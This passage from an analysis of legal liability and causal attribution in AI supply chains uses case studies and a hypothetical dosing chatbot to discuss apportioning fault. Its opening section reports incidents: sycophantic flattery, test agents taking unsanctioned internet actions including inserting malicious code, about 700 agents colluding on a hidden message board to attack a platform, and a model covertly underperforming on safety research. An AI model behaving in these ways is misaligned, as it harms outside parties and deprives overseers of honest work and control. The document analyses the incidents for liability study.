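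The ablation is good evidence that the scaffold contributed to the behaviour, since the behaviour depended on the instructions. It is much weaker evidence that the model played no part, because it changed only the instructions and cannot show what a different model would have done with them. The instruction to reflect a post's tone also gave users who wrote extremist posts some influence over the replies.

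xAI controlled both the model and the instructions, so its own responsibility hardly depends on how the cause divides between them. The division would matter much more if another company had written the instructions. Outsiders could not check it properly. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so anyone can try similar lines on a current model, but the explanation gave no harm rates or numbers of runs, and only xAI had the code and model as they were that day.

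### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

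One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an interaction between training decisions, like the one between layers in the dosing case. Testing each change alone would not have revealed it. To measure it, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and compare them. Its explanation included no such results.

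OpenAI made all the training decisions. Users supplied the ratings, but OpenAI decided to train on them, so users bear little or no fault for their part in the cause. Outsiders could test the flattering model while it was available, but only OpenAI could retrain it without one of the changes.

### The UK cybertesting incident

In a July 2026 incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shared control of the system with the model's developer. AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. Willison (2026) quotes its technical report, which lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, these occurred in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the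 most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Several things AISI did could count as causes. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks were also misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also didn't tell the models not to manipulate people, because it had not realised that models with alignment training would need that instruction.

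In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the project. The institute reran the scenario with some facts changed. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, and so points towards Anthropic's training. In its assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

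This result does not clear AISI. The baseline for measuring the institute's contribution should be a careful test, with a solvable task and an instruction not to involve outsiders. If that test produced few attacks, AISI's choices would be but-for causes of many of the original attacks, even if a better-trained model would also have avoided them. If the original rate was 10 in 122, showing that a change halves it would take more than 500 runs of each version.

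AISI also changed the model layer. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that different training could have reduced the risk. But their outputs also included more statements that they were being tested. If recognising the test made them behave better, the replay would overstate how safely they would act in a real episode. Outsiders could not easily check this, because a faithful repeat requires Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off.

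Anthropic had reported three earlier incidents in which a different layer appeared to have failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models had reached real computer systems because another company's test environment was misconfigured, and that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Because the model was acting on false information, the operator of that environment may have contributed more than AISI did.

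For those earlier incidents, Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. This access solves much of the problem of scattered evidence, but it depends on the company's consent, and whether a court could order similar access is a separate question.

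### The attack on Hugging Face

METR also investigated a more serious incident, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

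These findings explain how the attack developed, but they do not measure how much each layer contributed. To measure that, investigators would need to rerun the evaluation under different conditions, for example with the agents properly isolated or with the scoring rules disclosed from the start. If isolation alone prevented the attack, the failure to isolate the agents would be a but-for cause, and the model's willingness to attack could be one too.

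If 700 agents took part and far fewer would have been enough, removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. Looking for a single responsible agent would then fail for the same reason as looking for a single responsible training example among interchangeable ones. It makes more sense to measure the contributions of what the agents had in common, such as their training and the test environment.

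Both of those contributions came from OpenAI, which had trained the model and was running the evaluation. California has since sued the company over the attack. METR's involvement gave the findings some independence, but nobody else could repeat the work without OpenAI's agents and records.

### Covert underperformance on safety research

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's researchers gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research, and about 16% when it was research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

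This ablation is well designed for a question about rates. Because the tasks were matched, their difficulty does not explain the gap. Detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 490 independent graded items under each description, which a large developer can easily run. The person who set the task wrote the description, so it belongs to the prompt layer, but describing safety research accurately is hardly a fault. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol points to how OpenAI trained the newer model.

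When OpenAI looked for the origin of the behaviour, it found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but it could not identify the exact cause. Outsiders with access to GPT-6 Astra could repeat the comparison between descriptions, but only OpenAI could compare versions from different stages of training or retrain the model with something changed. The evidence is enough to identify the responsible company because OpenAI controlled all of the training. If one company had supplied the reward system and another had run the training, the same evidence would not show which had caused the gap.

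## Dividing damages by fault among several known causes

When the evidence shows that several parties caused a harm, a court has to decide how much each owes. American courts first ask whether the harm is divisible, meaning that there is a sound basis for working out which part each party caused. If it is, each party pays for its own part. Otherwise the court divides the loss by percentages of fault, and state law determines who bears the share of a party that cannot pay.

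### Harms that divide by cause

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows damages to be divided by cause if the parties caused distinct harms, or if there is a reasonable basis for determining how much each contributed to a single harm. The legal blog Schachtman Law quotes the Restatement's example of distinct harms, in which two people independently shoot someone at the same moment, one in the arm and the other in the leg. Each shooter pays for the wound they caused, even though the victim has only one hospital stay. Similarly, if a chatbot told a patient to take a dangerous dose and the clinic also left the conversation on a public server, the overdose and the loss of privacy would be separate harms.

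Pollution is the usual example of a single harm that a court can divide, and the best-known calculation is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant, a company that distributed farm chemicals in Arvin, California, let them leak into the ground for 28 years. The company was insolvent by 1989, and by 1998 state and federal agencies had spent more than $8 million on the site. Two railway companies owned a small part of the land, which they had leased to Brown & Bryant for 13 of the 28 years. Federal law made the railways, as landowners, liable for the whole cost unless they could prove a reasonable basis for dividing it.

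The trial court based its division on three figures:

- **Land:** the railways' parcel made up 19% of the site.
- **Time:** the lease covered 45% of the period in which Brown & Bryant operated.
- **Chemicals:** only two of the three main chemicals needed cleaning up on the railways' parcel, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed treatment.

Multiplying 0.19 by 0.45 by 0.66 gives 0.056, which the court rounded up to 6%. It then increased this by half to allow for errors, and held the railways liable for 9%.

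An appeals court found these figures too rough and made the railways liable for everything, but the Supreme Court restored the 9%. It conceded that the evidence for the two-thirds figure was weak. But land and time alone also come to about 9%, so dropping both the two-thirds figure and the allowance for error would not have changed the result. The trial court had also found that spills on the railways' parcel caused no more than 10% of the contamination, which gave the 9% some independent support.

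*The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (Mugdan, 2010) criticizes the calculation. One weakness is that multiplying land by time treats the railways' 0.9 acres as part of the site for all 28 years, although Brown & Bryant used them for only 13. The other 3.8 acres were in use throughout. If we count only land in use, the railways provided 11.7 of 118.1 acre-years, or 9.9%. The difference from the court's result is small because the parcel was small. If the two parcels had been the same size, the court's method would have given the railways a 22.5% share, while counting only land in use would have given them 31%.

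Nine per cent of the first $8 million is $720,000. Brown & Bryant could not pay, and the Supreme Court held that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, was not liable. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), the decision left the government with a substantial "orphan share", a share that nobody else was left to pay.

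### What an AI chain offers in place of land and time

An expert could easily compare how much training data each company supplied, how much computing power it used, or how long its version of the model was in service, but a company's share of the data is a poor guide to its share of the harm. The trial court in *Burlington Northern* could start from land and time because a business that uses more land for longer will usually spill more on it. But the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a few thousand bad examples can be enough to misalign a large model, so a fine-tuner cannot limit its share of the harm just by showing that it supplied little of the data.

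Counts of harmful outputs are much more useful when the harm consists of many incidents. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives 20 wrong doses a month for six months without the fine-tune, then 95 a month for four months with it. The clinic spends $500,000 examining the 500 patients affected. At the old rate, the last four months would have produced 80 wrong doses instead of 380. If the number and type of patients stayed the same, the fine-tune added about 300 wrong doses, which account for $300,000 of the cost.

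This is arguably a better basis for division than the size of a parcel of land, but it shows only that the fine-tuner did not cause $200,000 of the cost. The other $300,000 still has to be divided among several causes, because the extra wrong doses might not have reached patients if the base model had been more cautious or the clinic had left its dose check on.

The patient's overdose was a single event, so the injury can't be divided by counting smaller incidents. A company might propose dividing it by the Shapley shares from the table of risks, and point out that the Supreme Court accepted much cruder numbers. The argument would probably fail, because contamination adds up in a way that the overdose does not. At least 90% of the contamination would remain without the spills on the railways' land, whereas the risk to the patient falls from 0.80 to 0.04 without the fine-tuner's fault, so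 there would probably be no injury to divide. The Shapley formula splits joint effects equally by convention, and the Restatement warns against "arbitrary apportionment for its own sake".

### Dividing one injury by fault

A court would therefore treat the overdose as indivisible and use comparative fault, assigning each party a percentage. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two factors for choosing the percentages:

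- the nature of each party's conduct, including whether it knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm
- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm

The Restatement refers to percentages of "responsibility" rather than fault because a party can be strictly liable without having been careless. It has no formula for combining the nature of each party's conduct with the strength of its causal connection to the harm, so a jury has to weigh these two factors and choose the percentages.

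A Shapley share is evidence only about the causal connection between a party's conduct and the harm. Suppose that a month before the overdose, a pharmacist had warned the clinic about a near miss that the dose check would have caught, and the clinic still left the check off. None of the 16 probabilities in the table would change, so the clinic's Shapley share would stay at 20%. But the clinic's conduct would be much worse, and a jury could reasonably assign the clinic a larger percentage.

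The Shapley value is an incomplete measure even of the causal connection. Under the Restatement's commentary, the strength of that connection also depends on when the conduct occurred, how remote it was from the harm, and how the harm compares with the risks the conduct created. By design, the Shapley value does not account for timing. A developer that finished training its model a year before the overdose could argue that its connection to the injury was weaker than the clinic's, even if their Shapley shares were nearly equal.

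Suppose the jury in the dosing case reaches these percentages:

| Party | Shapley share | Percentage of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 17.5% | 20% |
| Fine-tuner | 37.5% | 40% |
| Clinic | 20% | 25% |
| Caregiver | 25% | 15% |

The caregiver's percentage is lower than the Shapley share because few laypeople know that kidney disease affects dosing. The clinic's percentage rises the most from its Shapley share because the clinic switched off a check whose purpose it understood. The fine-tuner keeps the largest percentage on the assumption that ordinary testing would have revealed the missing pharmacist advice. These adjustments are judgments, and another jury might reasonably have put the caregiver at 5% or 25%, a difference of $20,000 on a $100,000 loss.

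### When the fine-tuner cannot pay

If all four parties can pay, the patient recovers $100,000 and the percentages determine each party's final share. If the fine-tuner is insolvent and uninsured, somebody else must bear its $40,000 share.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The patient collects $20,000 from the developer, $25,000 from the clinic and $15,000 from the caregiver, for a total of $60,000, and bears the remaining $40,000 of the loss.

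Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $100,000 from any liable party, and would probably choose the developer, which is likely to have the most money. The developer can then bring a contribution claim, in which a party that has paid more than its share asks the others for theirs. It should recover $25,000 from the clinic and $15,000 from the caregiver, but nothing from the fine-tuner, so it ends up paying $60,000. If the patient had collected from the clinic instead, the clinic would have ended up paying $65,000.

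Some states avoid this dependence on the patient's choice by reallocating the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Those parties' percentages add up to 60, so the developer bears 20/60 (33.3%) of the loss, the clinic 25/60 (41.7%), and the caregiver 15/60 (25%).

These are the final amounts after any contribution claims:

| Rule | Developer | Clinic | Caregiver | Patient's unpaid loss |
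|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the developer paying first | $60,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Proportional reallocation | $33,333 | $41,667 | $25,000 | $0 |

The caregiver may be a relative with little money whom the patient would never sue. Under several liability, the patient would then recover only $45,000. With reallocation, the patient would still recover the full $100,000, with $44,444 from the developer and $55,556 from the clinic.

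Contribution claims also let courts consider fairness among defendants separately from the victim's claim. In *Burlington Northern*, the Supreme Court held that whether a harm is divisible depends on the evidence, not on fairness. But when one liable party seeks contribution from another under the same federal statute, the court can use whatever equitable factors it considers appropriate. A developer that paid the whole loss could therefore raise fairness arguments against the clinic that would not have reduced the patient's award.

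### Victims at fault, and liability thresholds

The calculation changes if the user is also the victim. Suppose the patient asked the chatbot personally, forgot to mention the kidney disease, and was 15% at fault. Under comparative fault, the patient can claim at most $85,000. If the fine-tuner is insolvent, the patient recovers $45,000 under several liability and $85,000 under joint and several liability. If the court reallocates the fine-tuner's share among everyone at fault, including the patient, the patient recovers $75,000.

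A few American jurisdictions apply a much harsher rule, contributory negligence. Under this rule, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Many other states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's fault but cut it to zero once that fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

Thresholds also limit joint and several liability. In a version that Nguyen and colleagues study, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be made to pay everything. If a blameless victim loses $100,000, a defendant with 50% of the fault owes $50,000, but one with 51% can owe the full $100,000. A difference of one percentage point can double what a defendant owes, but no test of an AI system could measure fault that precisely.

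In the dosing case nobody reaches 51%, so liability is several and the patient loses $40,000. If the developer had done its own fine-tuning, and the jury had added the developer's and fine-tuner's percentages together, the developer would have been 60% at fault and liable for the whole $100,000. A threshold therefore gives a developer a reason to leave risky fine-tuning to a separate company. Several liability without a threshold creates a similar incentive, because outsourcing the fine-tuning reduces what the developer owes from $60,000 to $20,000.

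### Indemnity contracts

Companies can shift a loss through an indemnity clause, a contract term in which one company promises to cover another's liability. If the clinic had agreed to indemnify the developer, the patient could still collect the developer's $20,000 share from it, but the developer could then demand that amount from the clinic. Under several liability, the clinic would pay $45,000 in total, although the jury assigned it only 25% of the fault.

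Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developers and deployers out of their experiment partly because they expect companies to settle it by contract before the harm or by negotiation afterwards. That is plausible for two large corporations, but a small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms. An indemnity is also worthless if the company that gave it cannot pay, as when a fine-tuner that promised the developer full protection becomes insolvent.

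### Colorado's two sets of rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* makes several liability the general rule for injuries. Joint liability applies only to people who deliberately pursue a common plan to commit a wrong, so four parties that made separate mistakes would not be jointly liable. The patient in the dosing case would therefore be left with $60,000.

A defendant in Colorado can also ask the jury to assign fault to a party the patient has not sued. The defendant normally has to name that party within 90 days of the start of the case and explain why the party was at fault. If the patient sued only the clinic, the clinic could name the other three and reduce its own liability to $25,000. The patient might then need to investigate a base model and a fine-tune to find out whom else to sue.

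A separate Colorado law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), deals with AI directly. The governor signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI act, which had no comparable rules on liability and indemnity, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The liability rules, in section 6-1-1707, cover claims of unlawful discrimination under existing state law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. The section would not help the patient, because an overdose is not discrimination.

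Suppose instead that an employer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool unlawfully disadvantages older people, and an applicant wins $100,000. The court has to divide the damages between the developer and the employer according to their relative fault, a term the act does not define. If the court finds the developer 70% at fault, the developer's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000.

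Section 6-1-1707 creates no new joint liability, but it leaves in place any that existing law allows, even though its heading includes the words "no joint and several liability". If existing discrimination law let the applicant collect the full damages from the employer, the section would not prevent it.

The developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If the developer sold the tool only for scheduling interviews and the employer used it to rank applicants, the developer would owe nothing under this section, though it could still be liable under other state laws. Developers therefore have a reason to describe permitted uses narrowly. But a restrictive user agreement would not easily protect a developer that advertises its tool for hiring, since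 advertising a use can be enough to bring it within the rule.

A fine-tuner can also count as a developer. The act's definition includes anyone who deliberately changes a system's intended use so that it becomes a tool for important decisions. It also includes companies that make components for such tools, unless they had no actual knowledge that their component was used in one. A base-model developer could therefore fall outside the act if it did not know how a customer was using its model.

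Section 6-1-1707 also voids contract terms that would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in the discrimination. The employer's promise to cover the developer's $70,000 would be unenforceable if the employer had used the tool as intended. If the employer had used it for something else, the developer could enforce the promise, provided the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires. Both companies can still buy insurance.

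Colorado already had a similar ban for construction contracts, because legislators found that builders were using contracts to shift the cost of their own negligence onto others. Neither ban covers a chatbot's dosing error, so a court would probably enforce the clinic's promise to indemnify the developer.

The act also requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. These can include version numbers and logs of changes, which would help an expert establish which model made a decision, but the act does not require anyone to preserve a working copy of that model.

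### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU makes liability for defective products joint and several. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which each member state must write into its own law, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It therefore covers the dosing case but not the discriminatory hiring tool, whereas section 6-1-1707 does the reverse.

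The patient would still have to prove the defect and the causal link, although the Directive's presumptions can ease that burden. If both the developer and the fine-tuner were liable as manufacturers of the chatbot or of a defective component, the patient could collect the full loss from either, so the developer would bear the fine-tuner's share if the fine-tuner were insolvent. A company that substantially modifies a product can also become its manufacturer, which may affect who is liable.

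A clinic that only uses a chatbot is not liable under the Directive, though it could be if it marketed the chatbot under its own name. The patient might still sue the clinic for negligence under national law. The caregiver is neither a manufacturer nor a seller, so they cannot be liable under the Directive.

The caregiver's mistake would not normally reduce the patient's award either. Under the Directive, a manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a third party's act helped cause the damage. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation because of the victim's own fault, or the fault of someone for whom the victim is legally responsible. If the patient had typed the question and left out the kidney disease, the award might be lower.

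A manufacturer that has paid can claim against others liable for the same damage, which the Directive calls recourse. National law determines the amounts, so two countries could divide the same loss differently even if they treat the patient identically. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot seek recourse from that company if it has agreed by contract not to. A large vendor could therefore bear the whole cost of a start-up's defective fine-tune. These contracts cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the patient.

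### Compensation, deterrence and fairness

Joint and several liability compensates the patient better when one party is insolvent, and AI supply chains can easily include a small fine-tuner with few assets. The patient also has less need to find every contributor. The developer and the clinic have contracts and records that could identify the fine-tuner, and either one has a reason to use them if it could owe the full damages. Under several liability, the same companies benefit from blaming someone who is absent or bankrupt, because each percentage point of fault they shift reduces what they owe.

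The effect on deterrence depends on whether the solvent parties can influence the insolvent one. Suppose the developer could have prevented this $100,000 loss by spending $30,000 to vet the fine-tuner. Under several liability, vetting would have saved the developer only $20,000 in damages, so the developer had no financial reason to do it. Under joint and several liability, vetting would have saved it $60,000. A developer that rents out its model can refuse customers, require tests or insist on insurance, but one that publishes its weights cannot choose who fine-tunes them. Extra liability may lead that developer to publish less without making any particular fine-tuner more careful.

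Too much liability can also discourage useful products. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault, and another defendant is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 of a $100,000 loss from the rich defendant. A developer that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes might raise its prices or stop serving clinics. Some patients would then have no chatbot, which might be better or worse for them than a flawed one.

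Several liability seems fair among defendants because a party that was 20% at fault pays 20% of the damages. The argument against it is that the percentages compare the defendants' faults and do not divide the injury into separate pieces. In the simplest version of the dosing case, the developer was a but-for cause of the entire overdose, so making it cover the fine-tuner's share still charges it only for harm it caused. If either the careless developer or the blameless patient has to bear that $40,000, it seems fairer that the developer should.

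The reply is weaker when the solvent party is an ordinary user. Reallocation would raise the caregiver's share of the damages from $15,000 to $25,000 because a company the caregiver had never heard of went bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would impose joint and several liability on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Applied literally, the exception could make the caregiver liable for the whole $100,000.

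Reallocating the fine-tuner's $40,000 proportionally among the companies alone would avoid this. The developer would cover 20/45 of it and the clinic 25/45, bringing their totals to $37,778 and $47,222, while the caregiver would still owe $15,000. The patient would recover everything as long as the caregiver could pay. The argument for treating companies differently is that they can set prices, buy insurance and choose their business partners, whereas the caregiver could only decide what to type. This argument is less convincing for a small clinic, which may have had no more say over the fine-tune than the caregiver did.

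## When a later party's act shifts responsibility

Percentages of fault matter only among parties that are still liable. A company early in the chain may argue that it should not be liable at all because somebody later changed or misused the system. If the developer won that argument in the dosing case, it would owe nothing instead of $20,000.

### The argument that the last party should answer

The argument has three premises:

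1. The later party controlled the system when the harm occurred.
2. The earlier party could not have foreseen what the later party would do.
3. The earlier party could not have prevented the harm.

If all three are true, it seems unfair to hold the earlier party responsible. But the order of events alone proves little about responsibility. The user is nearly always the last person to direct a chatbot, so a rule that blamed the last party would hold the caregiver responsible for the whole overdose. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also bases legal duties on control and foreseeability, but adds benefit and capability. The caregiver earned nothing from the chatbot and had no way to test it.

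The premises hold to different degrees in three common situations:

| Situation | Did the later party have control? | Was its act unforeseeable? | Was the earlier party unable to prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company fine-tunes a model hosted by its developer | Partly | Usually not | Usually not |
| A company trains the safeguards out of an open-weight model | Yes | No | Only after release |
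| A user misuses a product as its maker predicted | Only over the prompt | No | Depends on the safeguards available |

The fine-tuner of a hosted model chooses the examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights, so it can reject the data, test the result or end the service. Still, Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service to act on harmful instructions. A developer might reasonably miss a disguised attack like that, but it would have less excuse for missing the loss of the pharmacist advice, which a few test questions could reveal.

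The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can retrain it. Teichmann reasons that the burden shifts to whoever takes the model and deploys it, because the original developer has given up control. But the developer chose to publish the weights, and Williams and colleagues report that others can remove a model's safety training cheaply while keeping most of its abilities. The developer can therefore foresee the removal. It cannot recall the weights afterwards, but it could have withheld them or left dangerous material out of the training data.

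The user who falsely claimed to be a specialist running an approved trial is an example of the third situation. If the developer's tests had shown that people would try this, the second premise is false. The third premise is also false if a practical safeguard existed, such as refusing extreme doses no matter who asks.

### Superseding cause and foreseeable misuse

In American law, a superseding cause is a later act that ends an earlier party's liability, even though the harm would not have happened without the earlier party's conduct. The later party's carelessness is not normally enough to end that liability. Under the Restatement (Third), the earlier party remains liable for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct negligent.

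Releasing an overconfident base model is negligent because people may act on a wrong dose without checking it. A fine-tune that removes the model's advice to check doses makes that mistake more likely, so a court would probably not treat it as a superseding cause. The developer would have a much better case for superseding cause if the fine-tuner had deliberately trained the model to poison patients.

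The fine-tuner could make the same argument about the clinic, but switching off a dose check is ordinary carelessness, which a company that sells models to clinics should expect. If the fine-tuner had warned the clinic in writing that the model no longer recommended a pharmacist and needed the dose check, and the clinic switched the check off anyway, a court might treat that informed decision as a superseding cause.

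If the clinic's conduct superseded the faults of both the developer and the fine-tuner, those two parties would owe nothing, despite their 20% and 40% shares. If the loss were then divided in the jury's original ratio of 25 to 15, the clinic would bear $62,500 and the caregiver $37,500. This all-or-nothing effect is a reason to use the doctrine sparingly. A jury can already assign a reckless clinic a high percentage of fault without releasing everyone else, and the Restatement's commentary recognises that comparative fault has reduced the need for superseding cause.

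Hacker and Holweg (2025) similarly argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a base-model developer generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how someone else uses the model. They make exceptions for inadequate warnings and foreseeable misuse, citing an Ohio ruling that a product can be defective if its maker failed to design against a misuse it should have expected.

The caregiver's incomplete question would therefore do little to help the fine-tuner or the clinic escape liability. Anyone who offers a dosing chatbot to the public should expect people to leave out medical facts. The patient would still have to show that a reasonable design or warning would have helped, such as having the chatbot ask about kidney disease before suggesting a dose.

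### Suppliers of components and modified products

A base model resembles a part that one manufacturer sells to another. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a finished product and that integration made the product defective. A company that sells screws without defects, for example, does not have to inspect every machine that contains them.

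In the dosing case, the patient could argue that the model's overconfidence was a defect in the component itself. The developer would reply that the model was sound for general use and unsuitable only for dosing. That defence would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped build the clinic's chatbot. The fine-tuner also supplies a component, and the same defence would be weaker for it if it had sold the model specifically to clinics.

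The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose models because a component is defective only in relation to a purpose. A valve has a rated pressure, but these models have no comparable limit. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (*Journal of Tort Law*, 2025) adapts the rule by proposing factors for courts to consider, including each party's expertise and level of participation, the context of deployment, and whether suppliers should have foreseen specific uses and risks. Courts would also ask at what stage safety measures would have been most efficient. This factor favors holding the clinic responsible, since it only had to leave its dose check on, and perhaps also the fine-tuner, which could have kept the pharmacist advice in its examples.

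The substantial-modification defence concerns changes made to a product after it leaves the manufacturer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was injured by a plastic-moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose safety guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of a foreseeable modification. Some other states allow claims over the design as well if the modification was foreseeable.

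The pharmacist advice was a safeguard, like the guard on the grinder. Under the New York rule, the developer might not be liable for failing to make that advice harder to remove, but it might still have had a duty to warn fine-tuners that training a model to be brief could remove it. The defence also would not cover the model's overconfidence, which existed before the fine-tune and remained afterwards.

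Whether the clinic's decision shifts responsibility depends largely on how the vendor supplied the dose check. If the product came with an ordinary off switch, using it was hardly a modification. If the clinic had to rewrite the software to disable the check, that would be much more like cutting a hole in a safety gate.

### The defence that California has abolished

A defendant might also try to treat the AI system itself as the last party. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 and codified at Civil Code section 1714.46, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to all four parties in the dosing case.

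The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. The bill therefore ruled out a possible defence more than it changed the outcome of known cases. Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour, even evidence relevant to causation or another party's fault. A September 2025 amendment clarified that such evidence remains admissible.

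Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The developer could therefore argue that the fine-tune was a superseding cause or a substantial modification, or that the clinic should bear a larger percentage of the responsibility.

The hardest cases will involve behaviour that surprised everyone. A fine-tuner is not allowed to plead that its model acted autonomously, but it can plead that no reasonable company could have predicted what the training would do. The same evidence can support both arguments, but under the second the court must at least consider what the company should have known and tested.

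### How EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to a company's legal status. Under Article 25, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a later party can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system.
- It changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

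The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, although it normally has to cooperate with the new one. Hacker and Holweg argue, for example, that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it uses ChatGPT for an initial screening of a few job applicants, even if staff check the result by hand.

Draft Commission guidance from May 2026 complicates that example. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. The developer of a general chatbot could then be a high-risk provider before any employer used the chatbot for hiring. Like Colorado's intended-use limit, this gives developers a reason to describe permitted uses narrowly. The duties will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to safety components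 in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not cover and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. If the clinic's chatbot were a high-risk medical system, switching off a required dose check could qualify. But Article 25 covers finished systems, and a fine-tuner often works on a model before anyone has built a system around it.

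The Act does not specify when fine-tuning someone else's general-purpose model makes a company its provider. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

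If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

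Neither status decides who pays damages. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. It is not liable if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. In the dosing case, a fine-tuner that counted as a manufacturer could be liable for the missing pharmacist advice but might have a defence to a claim based only on the base model's overconfidence.

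The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" matter most for hosted models. Under the Directive, a manufacturer's control includes modifications by others that it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service authorises its customers' fine-tunes, so it may remain liable for defects those fine-tunes introduce. Similarly, according to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, control of the weights may help to decide whether the developer or its customer has modified the model. The patient might therefore have a stronger product-liability claim against the developer if the fine-tuner used the developer's service than if it retrained a downloaded copy.

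### Whether compute measures contribution

The Commission uses compute because it expects a modification on this scale to change the model significantly, and in ways its original provider could not reasonably foresee. The threshold is relative because the same training examples require more compute on a larger model. A company can usually estimate its compute before training, so it can predict whether it will cross the threshold.

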